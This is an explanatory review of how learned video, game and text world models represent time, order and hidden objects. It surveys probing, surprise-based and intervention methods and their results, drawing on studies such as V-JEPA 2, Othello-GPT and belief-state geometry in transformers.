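# Time and object persistence in learned world models, and what probing studies show

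## What world models are, and what it means for an object to persist

In machine learning, a world model is a learned system whose internal state can be used to predict what happens next in an environment, such as a street in front of a car, a board game or a passage of text. The system is almost always a neural network, which is a long calculation with millions or billions of numbers, called weights, that training adjusts until the output is close to what actually happened next. At any moment, much of an environment is out of view, and what happens next often depends on what happened earlier. It therefore matters whether the network's internal state reflects the order and direction of events, and whether it still represents an object that has gone behind something else.

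Ha and Schmidhuber used the term early on, in *World Models* (2018). They trained a recurrent network (one that passes a running state from each step to the next) on recordings of video games, then trained a game-playing agent inside the network's imitation of the game. NVIDIA uses the term similarly in *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025), where a world model takes the video so far, plus an action or some other disturbance, and outputs the next observation.

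Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, require more than good output. They say a network contains a world model only if some simple function, such as a weighted sum, maps its internal state onto a simplified state of the world. As a counterexample, they describe a lookup table from tic-tac-toe move sequences to boards, which would predict every next board perfectly, though few people would say it models the game. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) finds one usage in the literature centred on prediction and another centred on understanding, and puts understanding first. The looser usage, based on prediction, is handy for naming systems, but the stricter one poses the harder question, because a system can produce output good enough to be called a world model and still hold no usable state for a ball behind a screen.

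### From video to activations

Most current video models are vision transformers, networks that divide an image into small squares called patches, usually 16 by 16 pixels. For video, each patch extends over a few consecutive frames and is called a tubelet. Meta's V-JEPA 2 (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) uses tubelets that are 16 by 16 pixels and two frames deep, so a clip of T frames, each H pixels high and W wide, yields T/2 × H/16 × W/16 tubelets. For example, 16 frames at 224 by 224 pixels yield 8 × 14 × 14 = 1,568 tubelets.

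A learned linear map turns the colour values in each tubelet into one list of numbers. Each layer of the network then recomputes every list and can use attention to mix in information from the lists of other tubelets. A tubelet's list at a given layer is called an activation. Because of this mixing, the activation for a patch of blank wall may contain information about something elsewhere in the clip.

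Attention alone ignores the order of the tubelets, so designers add a code for position. V-JEPA 2 divides each tubelet's list of numbers into three roughly equal segments, which encode time, height and width. Because the input already includes each tubelet's position, finding frame numbers in the activations would not be surprising. Li and colleagues account for this in their definition by calling a world model "learned" only if no function as simple as the probe could read it directly from the input.

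### Four ways to train a predictor

Training needs an objective, a number that measures how wrong the output is. Four objectives account for most of the models in this field.

V-JEPA, the predecessor of V-JEPA 2, learns to predict hidden activations. Bardes, Garrido and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Feature Prediction for Learning Visual Representations from Video*, hide large blocks of a clip, about 90% of it on average, which would leave some 157 of those 1,568 tubelets. This hiding is called masking. An encoder turns the visible tubelets into activations. A predictor takes these, along with markers for the missing positions, and outputs an activation for each missing tubelet. The loss is

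‖P(Δ, E(x)) − sg(Ē(y))‖₁

where x is the visible part, y the full clip, Δ the set of missing positions, E the encoder and P the predictor. The bars stand for the sum of absolute differences, which counts only the hidden positions. Ē is a second copy of the encoder whose weights trail behind those of the first as a running average, and sg means that training makes no adjustments through that term. Without these precautions the error could fall to zero in a useless way, with the encoder producing the same constant for every video. The attraction of the method is that the target need not include what nobody could predict, such as the exact position of every leaf on a tree.

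*VideoMAE* (Tong, Song and colleagues, 2022), by contrast, masks 90 to 95% of the tubelets and trains a decoder to reconstruct the missing pixels. Its loss is the average squared difference between the true and reconstructed pixel values, so errors in details such as leaves increase the loss.

Language models predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. The network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the loss is the sum of −log P(vᵢ | v₁, …, vᵢ₋₁) over the tokens that actually occurred. One branch of the Cosmos family does the same with video. A separate tokenizer first compresses the clip eightfold in time and sixteenfold in height and width, and encodes the result as integers from a vocabulary of 64,000. A transformer then predicts each integer using only the earlier ones, whereas V-JEPA and VideoMAE receive visible tubelets from the whole clip, including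 later frames.

Most video generators learn to remove noise, a technique called diffusion. Training adds random noise n of strength σ to a clean video x₀, and the network D has to recover the original. In Cosmos, the loss is the average of ‖D(x₀ + n; σ) − x₀‖². To generate a video, the network starts from pure noise and removes it in steps. According to *Image Generation Models* (2026), the first video diffusion models treated a block of frames as a single object and added noise to all of them at once, so early and late frames take shape together. Wan2.1, a popular open generator, uses a closely related method called flow matching. As *Scaling Zero-Shot Reference-to-Video Generation* (2025) explains, training blends clean video z₀ and noise ε as (1 − t)z₀ + tε, and the network predicts the direction from one to the other. Here t measures the amount of noise, not time in the video.

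A single system can combine objectives. NVIDIA's *Cosmos 3* (2026) generates text by next-token prediction, and video, sound and robot actions by denoising.

### Order, direction, duration, elapsed time

"Representing time" can mean representing order, direction, duration or elapsed time, and a model may manage one without the others. Order is which event came before which. Direction, or the arrow of time, is what distinguishes a video played forward from the same video played backward. A swinging pendulum passes through its positions in a definite order but looks much the same in reverse, while a glass shattering on the floor looks clearly different. Duration is how long something lasts in seconds. Elapsed time is how long ago something happened, such as the minutes since the kettle went on, and it keeps growing even when nothing in view changes.

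Numbering video frames 1, 2, 3 gives a network their order but not the time between them. One step in a video at 24 frames per second covers 2.5 times as much real time as one step at 60. *Cosmos 3* therefore scales each step by 6 divided by the number of compressed steps per second, where 6 is the rate for ordinary video at 24 frames per second after fourfold compression. Video at 60 frames per second has 15 compressed steps per second, so its index advances by only 0.4 each time. The scaled index supplies duration as part of the input. But no index supplies the time since a particular event, because the network must first register that the event took place.

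### Tracking, permanence and identity

Tracking is following an object's position over time, usually while it is in view, as when you watch a cyclist cross an open square. Object permanence is keeping a state for an object that is no longer visible, as when you shut a drawer on your keys and still expect them to be inside. Identity is being one and the same object at two moments, whether or not it looks the same. If somebody moves your mug and a colleague's identical one, which mug is yours is a question of identity, and you can't answer it by looking at them.

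A model can have one of these abilities without the others. *Tracking Is Not Permanence* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) gives the example of a hand that has closed over a coin. A model can track the hand very well and still lose the coin if it keeps no state for it. Permanence can also exist without identity, as when an observer expects two balls behind a screen but no longer knows which is which. *Training Object Permanence in World Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) separates identity from location with an animated scene in which two marked boxes close over different objects, swap places and open again. An observer who remembers only where each object was last seen will expect each one in the wrong box.

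The distinctions come from the study of infants. Jean Piaget, in *The Construction of Reality in the Child* (1954), treated permanence as the central achievement of an infant's early development and, in the summary by Zhang and colleagues, held that it develops gradually from the child's own actions. A test that depends on reaching may underrate a baby who cannot yet reach well, so Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman measured looking instead in *Object permanence in five-month-old infants* (1985). The infants first grew used to a screen that swung back and forth through a half circle, like a drawbridge. Then the experimenters placed a box behind it. In one event the screen stopped when it reached the hidden box, and in the other it swung all the way through the space the box should have filled. The infants looked longer at the impossible swing, even though they were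 already used to that movement.

Infants may look longer for simpler reasons, such as a preference for certain patterns of movement. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) note in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* that the familiarisation trials partly address this concern. Later experiments, reviewed by Zhang and colleagues, found the effect in younger infants, at about three and a half months. Researchers have since applied the method, known as violation of expectation, to machines, measuring prediction error, or surprise, instead of looking time.

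### Why prediction can require memory

In a simple example, a video shows two screens side by side with no gap between them. A ball rolls behind the left screen. At each time step, it has a 0.1 probability of moving, unseen, behind the right screen, where it stays. Once the ball is hidden, every frame is the same picture of two screens, so a system that uses only the current frame cannot distinguish this scene from one without a ball.

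The best possible predictor keeps a probability for each hidden state of the scene, often called a belief, and revises it at each step. It begins by moving probability in the way the ball moves:

left(n+1) = 0.9 × left(n)

right(n+1) = right(n) + 0.1 × left(n)

Then it multiplies each probability by the chance of the new observation, given that hidden state, and rescales the results to add up to 1. The two closed screens look the same wherever the ball is, so the observation doesn't change the probabilities while the screens stay closed. The probabilities for left and right start at 1 and 0, then become 0.90 and 0.10, then 0.81 and 0.19, and after three steps 0.73 and 0.27.

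Suppose somebody now lifts the left screen far enough to expose half the space behind it, and no ball appears. That would happen half the time if the ball were on the left, and always if it were on the right. The left probability therefore drops to 0.729 × 0.5, or about 0.36, against 0.27 for the right. After rescaling, the empty view has shifted the belief to 0.57 left and 0.43 right. While the screens stay shut, the left probability after n steps is 0.9 to the power n, so the belief alone is enough to calculate how long ago the ball went in.

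World models implement this kind of memory in different ways. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) describes a recurrent state that the network recomputes at each step from the state's previous value, the last action and a compressed version of the last observation. This state can hold information that no single observation contains, which is the reason *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) gives for using a recurrent network when part of the environment is out of view. A transformer can instead use earlier tokens directly, as long as they still fit in its input.

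How much of a model's belief appears in its output depends on the training objective. Bardes and colleagues show that, for a single number, predicting the median gives the lowest absolute error. With two possible outcomes, the median is the more likely one. An ideal predictor trained on absolute error would therefore report a ball behind the left screen up to the sixth step, when the probability is 0.53, and no ball from the seventh, when it is 0.48. Squared error favours the mean, so after three steps, when the probability is 0.73, an ideal pixel reconstructor would draw the ball at 73% strength. A next-token model can put the 0.73 directly into its output probabilities. An ideal diffusion model would show the ball there in about 73 of every 100 videos it generated.

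All of this describes ideal predictors, and training may not produce one. While the ball stays behind the screen, the correct prediction for that region is the screen, so forgetting the ball doesn't raise a pixel predictor's loss. Forgetting raises the loss only if the scene reveals the ball, and even then only slightly. Suppose the left screen is removed after three steps. A forecast of 0.73 has an average logarithmic loss of 0.58, while a predictor that remembers only that the ball is behind one of the screens assigns 0.5 and has a loss of 0.69. Remembering where and when the ball went in therefore lowers the loss by 0.11, and only on the few tokens where the ball might appear, out of 12,800 in a Cosmos training sequence. Clip length is another limit. V-JEPA was trained on clips of roughly three seconds, so nothing in its objective could favour remembering an object for a minute.

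A network may also fill in the missing part from what surrounds it. Neighbouring video frames are nearly identical, and Tong and colleagues point out that a network can often restore a masked tubelet by copying the matching visible one from a moment earlier or later. To prevent this, they use a tube mask, which hides the same places in every frame. With 90% of the clip masked, tube masking gave 69.6% accuracy on a dataset of actions defined by motion, compared with 68.3% for random masking. *Image Classifiers are Efficient Self-Supervised Video Representation Learners* (2026) reports a similar gain of about one point.

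Tube masks prevent a model from copying the hidden block from another frame, but they leave the block's surroundings visible in every frame. If the block lies on a brick wall, continuing the bricks will nearly always be right, except in the rare case where a ball has rolled into the block. Xie and Alanwar suspect that this is why V-JEPA 2 builds its predictions from the present frame and not from the past, though they say their experiments support this explanation but don't isolate the masks as the cause.

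## How a model's internal state is read

For a clip of 16 frames, each layer of the Large version of V-JEPA 2 outputs 1,568 activations of 1,024 numbers each, or about 1.6 million numbers. Nobody can tell by looking at them whether they contain information about a ball hidden behind a screen. Researchers therefore train a second, much smaller model to detect that information, measure the errors in the original model's predictions, or change the activations and see how the output changes.

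### Linear and attentive probes

A probe takes activations as input and outputs a property that the researcher already knows for each training clip, such as the side on which a ball disappeared. The network's own weights stay fixed, and the researcher scores the probe on clips outside its training set. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, write the linear probe as

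p = softmax(Ah + b)

where h is an activation, A is a table of learned weights with one row per possible answer, and b is a list of learned constants. The softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities that add up to 1. For a quantity such as speed, the probe outputs Ah + b directly. The usual score is then R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always giving the average.

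Each layer of a video model has many activations, but the formula takes only one. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) mostly average the activations of all tubelets. They then train a separate probe for each layer to find the depth at which a property becomes readable.

A linear probe takes a weighted sum of features, so it can miss information that the features contain. Suppose two features are equal, (0,0) or (1,1), whenever the ball is on the left, and different, (0,1) or (1,0), whenever it is on the right. The features determine the side, but no weighted sum separates the two cases. Ghorbani (2026), in *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate*, found something similar in the compressed video on which the generator Wan2.1 operates. The task was to pick the physically possible video over an impossible one,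 with chance at 50%. A linear probe on the average over time and space scored 52%, and one that kept the time axis and a coarse grid of positions scored 54%. When Ghorbani gave the probe the absolute size of the change from each frame to the next, which is simple to calculate but not with a weighted sum, it scored 78%.

An attentive probe learns which activations to weight before it classifies. In the version that Han, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Arrow of Time*, use,

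aᵢ = softmaxᵢ((W_Q q) · (W_K hᵢ) / √d)

z = Σᵢ aᵢ W_V hᵢ

p = softmax(MLP(z))

Here hᵢ is the activation of tubelet i, d is its length, and the query q is a learned list of numbers. The three W tables are also learned. The first line scores each tubelet against the query and turns the scores into weights aᵢ that add up to 1, the second takes the weighted sum, and the third passes it through a small neural network (an MLP). The weighting helps when the evidence is in a few places, because an attentive probe can put nearly all its weight on one tubelet, while a plain average gives each of the 1,568 tubelets a weight of 0.06%. However, an attentive probe is also more able to work out the answer by itself.

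### The time-average blind spot

Suppose two clips show the same two frames in opposite order, and each frame has two features. Clip A is (1,0) then (0,1), and clip B is (0,1) then (1,0).

| Input to the final classifier | Clip A | Clip B |
|---|---|---|
| Average over time | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Both frames, in order | (1, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 1, 0) |
| Attention without time codes | (0.88, 0.12) | (0.88, 0.12) |
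| Attention with time codes | (0.98, 0.02) | (0.02, 0.98) |

Both clips have the same time average, so no probe given only that average can tell them apart. A probe that keeps the time axis can distinguish them using just the first number in the second row, which is 1 for clip A and 0 for clip B.

Attention alone doesn't distinguish the two clips. In the third row, the query gives the frame (1,0) a score of 2 and the frame (0,1) a score of 0, which the softmax turns into weights of 0.88 and 0.12. Each frame gets the same weight wherever it occurs, so both clips give the same sum. If each frame also carries a code for its position in time, the query can favour the first frame. A score advantage of 4 gives that frame a weight of 0.98, and the two clips then give different sums. The same codes wouldn't help the plain average, because they average to the same value in both clips.

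In *Order Matters*, Ponbagavathi and Roitberg (2025) tested probes on actions that are nearly each other's reverse, such as picking up a tool and laying it down. Reversing the frames hardly changed the accuracy of ordinary attention-based probes. A probe without time codes scored 74% on ten such pairs, using features from the image encoder DINOv2. Their own probe, which adds time codes and some smaller changes, scored 82%. A probe that always recognised the pair but chose between its two actions at random would score 50%, so the 74% must come partly from differences between the actions other than their order.

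A clip and its exact reversal differ only in the order of their frames. Han and colleagues trained their attentive probe to separate forward from backward clips and got 50.0% with DINOv2. DINOv2 processes each frame separately, and their formula contains no time code, so the probe could only perform at chance unless time codes entered elsewhere in the set-up. V-JEPA 2's layers mix information between frames, so the activation of a single tubelet can encode leftward motion, and this information remains after averaging. If a probe on V-JEPA 2's averaged activations can separate forward from backward clips, the network itself has built a feature that depends on frame order.

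### Control tasks and matched controls

A probe's high score may reflect what the probe itself learned in training rather than what the model represents. Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks to measure how much a probe can memorise. Their probes predicted each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and used that label wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn these labels only by recognising each word and memorising its label.

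A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. An MLP with 1,000 hidden units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. With 10 hidden units, the MLP still scored 97.2% on the real task, and its selectivity rose to 16.6 points.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that these random-label control tasks look little like language. In its example, "love" can be a noun or a verb but has only one label in the control task, so the ideal solution is pure memorisation. This limits the controls' usefulness for video, because an attentive probe might compute a ball's direction from its positions in successive frames without memorising anything, and random labels wouldn't expose that.

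Matched controls test whether a probe reads the property itself or something correlated with it. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether transplanting an activation from a language model's written-out reasoning will succeed. Transplants from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. The control probes are trained on real labels shuffled only among activations from the same position, so they can learn which positions succeed more often but nothing else. The real probes' AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure, was higher than the controls' by an average of 0.28 on one model and 0.26 on another.

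For a hidden ball, the equivalent would be to shuffle the labels "ball" and "no ball" only among clips in which the screen has been closed for the same length of time. Two-worlds tests use clips that are already matched, so they look alike when the model's state is read and differ only in what is hidden.

### What a layer adds to a simpler baseline

Even a well-controlled probe may find only information that was already obvious from the input. Subtracting the score of a probe on a simpler baseline to correct for this can mislead. Suppose the baseline probe can answer a yes-or-no question for 80 of 100 clips and guesses at random on the other 20, so it is expected to get 90 right. A probe on a layer of the model can answer only for those other 20 and guesses on the rest, so it is expected to get 60 right. The difference is −30, which suggests that the layer adds nothing, even though the baseline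 and the layer together contain the answers for all 100 clips.

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, instead give the baseline B to both probes and measure

gain = Perf([B; h]) − Perf([B; 0])

where Perf is a probe's score, the brackets join two lists of numbers, and 0 is a list of zeros in place of the layer's activation. In the example the gain is 100 − 90 = 10 clips. The choice of B matters a great deal. For a ball behind a screen, a natural baseline is the current frame, which shows only the screen, so any gain must come from earlier frames.

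The method rests on the idea of usable information. In classical information theory, processing can never add information, so no layer contains more about a video than its pixels do. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of an encrypted message. It contains as much information as the plain text, but a reader who can't break the code gets nothing from it. They define the information from X about Y that a family V of probes can use as

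I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

Here H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average of −log p that any probe in the family can reach, where p is the probability the probe gives to the correct answer. H_V(Y) is the same quantity for probes without access to X. If clips A and B are equally common, a linear probe that receives both frames in sequence can get 1 bit of information about the frames' order, while any probe that receives only the average of the frames gets 0 bits. Unlike classical information, usable information can grow from layer to layer, just as decrypting a message increases the information a reader can use.

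Ghorbani applied conditional probing to generators of human movement, using each model's current estimate of the finished movement as the baseline. A fifth of the way through generation, linear probes predicted the final movement's balance with an R² of 0.84 from the best layer and 0.72 from the estimate. This gap suggested that the layer held information the estimate lacked, but a carefully tuned nonlinear readout of the estimate reached 0.889 with or without the layer. To check that the test could detect a small gain, Ghorbani planted an artificial signal in the layer that added 0.005 to a linear readout's R², and the procedure found it. This makes the null result for balance convincing, though it doesn't settle the wider dispute over hidden knowledge in generators.

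### Surprise

Violation-of-expectation tests need no probe, because they use the network's own predictions. Garrido and colleagues compute the surprise of V-JEPA at time t as

S(t) = ‖P(E(x from t to t+C)) − Ē(x from t to t+C+M)‖₁

This is V-JEPA's training loss with future frames as the hidden part. The model receives C frames, and the comparison covers only the next M. The window, usually 16 frames long, then moves forward two frames. A clip's score is either the average or the maximum of S(t).

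Possible events can also be hard to predict, for example when a new object enters the picture. On IntPhys, a benchmark of computer-generated clips, Garrido and colleagues therefore try several values of C for each starting frame and keep the lowest surprise. This removes many of the spikes in surprise that possible events cause.

Riochet, Ynocente Castro and colleagues (2018), in *IntPhys 2019*, built the clips in matched sets of four. Each scene begins with one or two objects, a screen rises and falls, and the scene ends with one or two objects. The two clips in which the number stays the same are possible, and the two in which it changes are impossible. Together, the possible clips contain exactly the same frames as the impossible ones, so any score that adds up a value for each frame gives both pairs the same total. The time average failed above for the same reason.

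There are two ways to score a model on these sets. The relative error rate is the share of sets in which the model rates the possible clips as less plausible than the impossible ones. The absolute error rate is 1 minus the AUROC when clips from all sets are ranked together. The second test is harder because some scenes are more predictable than others. Suppose a busy scene has a surprise of 0.58 in its possible version and 0.59 in its impossible one, and a calm scene has 0.55 and 0.56. Comparing within each pair gives the right answer both times, but no single threshold separates the possible clips from the impossible ones, because the possible busy clip has a higher surprise than the impossible calm one.

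For object permanence, Garrido and colleagues found that the measured value was on average 0.0078 higher for the impossible clip than for its possible partner, with a standard deviation of 0.0063. Between scenes, the standard deviation was 0.012 for impossible clips and 0.016 for possible ones, so the effect was half to two thirds as large as the ordinary variation. For single clips, the maximum worked better than the average (0.61 against 0.577) because it excludes most of the scene's general difficulty. The average worked better for pairs.

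Small differences in surprise should be interpreted with caution. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) compared the frame-by-frame surprise of several V-JEPA models and found very similar curves for possible and impossible clips, so noise can change a verdict based on average surprise. Low-level cues can also raise scores. Garrido and colleagues found that untrained networks, which can't have learned to expect anything, scored 58% on another benchmark's test of whether objects stay up without support.

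Unlike a probe, surprise shows that the difference between the clips affects the error of the model's own predictor, but it doesn't identify what the predictor expected. Riochet and colleagues also point out that a system might do well on such a test and still be unable to use its knowledge of physics in another task, such as answering questions.

### Ablation, steering and removal

In a causal intervention, researchers change a network's internal calculation and measure the effects. The simplest kind, ablation, switches off a component. Joseph and colleagues blocked attention between nearby tubelets in layers about a third of the way through V-JEPA 2. The R² for reading a ball's direction fell from 0.97 to 0.14, and accuracy at separating possible from impossible clips fell from 78% to 62%. Still-image classification barely changed, from 33.7% to 33.1%, so the damage was specific to tasks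 that involve time. Because all of these scores came from probes, the experiment identifies a calculation that makes the information readable but leaves open whether V-JEPA 2's predictor uses that information.

Steering pushes an activation along a direction w taken from a probe:

h′ = h + αw

where α sets the strength. If the model uses that direction for, say, leftward motion, its output should shift accordingly. Joseph and colleagues tried to set the direction of motion in V-JEPA 2 to chosen angles, again with a probe as the judge. Steering along a single probe direction missed the target by more than 80 degrees on average, little better than the 90 degrees of a random guess. Steering along all the probe directions they had found at that layer brought the error below half a degree. A failure to steer with one direction is therefore weak evidence that a model ignores a property.

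They had found these directions by repeated removal. The researcher trains a linear probe, deletes its direction from every activation,

h′ = h − ((w · h) / (w · w)) w

and trains a new probe on what remains, until no probe beats chance. For the direction of motion this took roughly 40 to 50 rounds, and for possible against impossible clips about 20.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used the same procedure to test whether word prediction in BERT, a language model, depends on the information a probe can detect. A linear probe on the final layer detected the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, against 59% for always giving the more common answer. Removing this information left word-prediction accuracy unchanged at 94%. Removing information about broad parts of speech, which a probe detected with 92% accuracy, cut word-prediction accuracy from 94% to 62%, while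 removing the same number of random directions as a control cut it only to 90%. They suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers, so the null result for phrase boundaries applies only to the point where they intervened.

Repeated removal can also take out too much. Elazar and colleagues had to delete 738 directions to erase detailed grammatical relations, which reduced word-prediction accuracy to 7%. Deleting 738 random directions was nearly as destructive, reducing it to 12%. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compared repeated removal with two newer, more precise methods, mean projection and LEACE. Random deletions did more harm than repeated removal in two of three cases, but never more than either newer method.

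### Present, easy to read, used

"The model represents the hidden ball" can mean three things. The first is that the activations contain the information, so some function of them, however complicated, would recover the ball's position. A probe that beats its controls is good evidence for this, but a probe that fails may be too weak. The second is that the information is easy to read, which depends on the kind of probe and is not evidence about the rest of the network. The third is that the model uses the information, so changing the ball's encoded position from left to right makes the model predict that the ball will reappear on the right. A model can use information that no linear probe finds, because its later layers can do more than take weighted sums.

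## State and time in models of text and games

Board games are well suited to probing studies because the rules determine the exact state of the board after every move, so a researcher can compare a probe's output with it. A network that receives only the moves has to work out the current board from past moves to predict which moves are possible next.

### Othello from a list of moves

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8 by 8 board, and each move flips the opposing discs it encloses. The games were sequences of random legal moves, written as square names such as F4. The model's top prediction was illegal in 93% of cases before training and 0.01% after. Memorising games can't explain this, because the rate was still only 0.02% when one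 of the four possible opening moves was chosen and every game starting with it was left out of the training set.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. A small neural network probe misclassified 1.7% of squares at the best layer, while a linear probe misclassified at least 20% at every layer. On an untrained copy of the model, both kinds of probe misclassified 25 to 29% of squares.

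To test whether the model uses its internal representation of the board, researchers adjusted its activations in small steps until the nonlinear probe classified one disc as the opposite colour. They then compared the model's top moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The model averaged 0.12 errors per position with the edit and 2.68 without it. The edits also worked for boards that no legal game can reach (0.06 errors against 2.59), so the model wasn't just recalling similar games.

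The linear probe had failed because of its labels. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) labelled each disc "mine" or "yours" relative to the current player, and the linear probe's accuracy rose from 75% to 99.6%. A disc's colour depends on whose disc it is and whether the move number is odd or even, and these combine in the same equal-or-different pattern that no weighted sum can separate. With the new labels, adding a single probe direction to the activations at each layer was enough to edit the model's board state, with 0.10 errors per position. A linear probe may therefore fail only because of the researcher's choice of labels, even when the model represents the state linearly.

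Othello-GPT has 8 layers for games of up to 60 moves, so it must combine many moves at once to compute the board. Nanda and colleagues found that it represents which discs have just flipped, but a transformer that applied these flips to the previous board one move at a time would need about one layer per move. In the second half of a game, Othello-GPT often computes the legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board, which suggests that it uses shortcuts that need only part of the board.

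How well probes could read a square also depended on how long its disc had kept its colour. With nonlinear probes of moderate size, Li and colleagues could read a square best when its state had lasted for an intermediate number of moves. The reading was less certain soon after a flip, and much later the model had partly lost the information.

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the test with seven language models, including T5, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and found similar board features in all of them. The result therefore doesn't depend on one small network, though every model was trained on Othello games.

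### Breakout and Pong from pixels

Game simulators have harder input because they receive pixels instead of moves. *Transformers are Sample-Efficient World Models* (2022) introduces IRIS, a simulator in which an agent learns to play, as in *World Models*. An autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and restore images, turns each frame into a few tokens. A transformer then predicts the tokens that follow. After two hours of real play, the agent trained in this simulator was better than humans at 10 of 26 Atari games. A later simulator, DIAMOND, generates frames by diffusion.

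Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, trained probes on both simulators, using 10,000 frames per game and reading the true positions from the game's own memory. These are the R² scores at the best layer for Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle sideways to bounce a ball at a wall of bricks:

| Model and probe | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRIS, linear | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.999 |
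| IRIS, small neural network | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.999 |
| DIAMOND, linear | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND, small neural network | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.999 |
| Raw pixels, linear | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.999 |

A linear probe reads the paddle's position equally well from the pixels, so the paddle scores give no information about the simulators. The ball scores show that the ball's position is easier to read from the models than from the pixels. In Pong, which has no bricks and fewer objects, linear probes on both models scored at least 0.97.

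However, little of this comes from the transformer, the part of IRIS that deals with time. A probe on the autoencoder alone, which processes one frame at a time, already reached 0.83 for the ball's horizontal position, and the transformer raised that to just 0.85. Zhang suggests that the autoencoder handles space and the transformer handles movement, and notes that single-frame probes can't fully evaluate this. Probing for the ball's direction, which no single frame contains, would be a better test, but the study probed only positions and scores.

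The causal evidence is also weaker than for Othello. Zhang pushed the activations in one layer of IRIS along the probe directions and measured how much the predictions for Breakout changed. The change grew steadily with the strength of the push (correlation 0.97) and was about 16 times larger for the paddle than for the ball. But a harder push in almost any direction should change the output more, and Zhang reports no comparison with random directions. Zhang also measured only the size of the change, while the Othello edits changed the predictions to match a particular new board, so the predicted ball in Breakout may not have moved to the intended place.

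### Beliefs about a hidden state

The moves of an Othello game determine the board completely. When the evidence leaves the state uncertain, the best predictor has to hold a belief, as with the ball that might have moved behind the second screen. Researchers study this with hidden Markov models, which are simple random processes. At each step, the process emits a token and moves to a new hidden state, with probabilities that depend only on the current hidden state. The belief changes with each token x according to the rule

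η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾1)

where η is the row of probabilities for the hidden states. Each entry of the table T⁽ˣ⁾ gives the probability of emitting x while moving from one particular state to another. The 1 is a column of ones, so the denominator rescales the new probabilities to add up to 1.

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a process that repeats a 0, a 1 and a random digit. An observer who joins midway has to work out which of the three comes next.

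| Digits so far | Belief (0 next, 1 next, random next) | Chance that the next digit is 1 | Chance that the one after it is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

All three beliefs give the same prediction for the next digit but different predictions for the digit after it. If a network trained on next-token prediction distinguishes them, its activations contain more information about the future than it needs to predict the next digit.

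Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on Mess3, a process with three hidden states. A belief about the hidden state consists of three probabilities, which can be plotted as a point in a triangle, and the beliefs that can arise in Mess3 form a fractal. A linear map from the 64 numbers of the final activation to the three probabilities reproduced this fractal. The result held when they fitted the map on 20% of the sequences and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the sequences, every point collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so the result depended on the match between activations and beliefs, not just on fitting to points that form a fractal.

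A second experiment tested for information beyond the next token. It used a process that emits two random bits and then a third bit that indicates whether the first two differ. Many different beliefs about the state of this process lead to the same next-token prediction. Distances between activations matched distances between beliefs with an R² of 0.95, and matched distances between next-token predictions with an R² of 0.31. The match with beliefs appeared only in the concatenated activations of all the layers, since the last layer can discard information that isn't needed to predict the next token.

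These experiments showed that a probe can read the belief but didn't test whether the network uses it. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) tried to steer the same Mess3 network, and the directions from an ordinary linear probe hardly worked. The probe read the belief almost perfectly, with a mean squared error of 0.0001, but steering along its directions missed the correct predictions by 0.21. When they added a penalty on large weights (ridge regression), the reading error rose to 0.004, but the steering error fell to 0.002, as good as with directions optimised for steering from the start.

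The reason lies in how a linear probe sets its weights. For one independent direction of variation in the activations,

w = cov / (var + λ/n)

where cov is the covariance with the property, var is the variance along that direction, λ is the penalty and n is the number of examples. Suppose one direction varies strongly (variance 10, covariance 1) and another barely varies (variance 0.0001, covariance 0.001). Without a penalty, their weights are 0.1 and 10, so the nearly constant direction dominates the probe even if the network ignores it. With λ/n = 0.01, both weights are about 0.1. Emneby and colleagues chose the penalty that gave the best steering, so their result is strong evidence that the network uses the belief.

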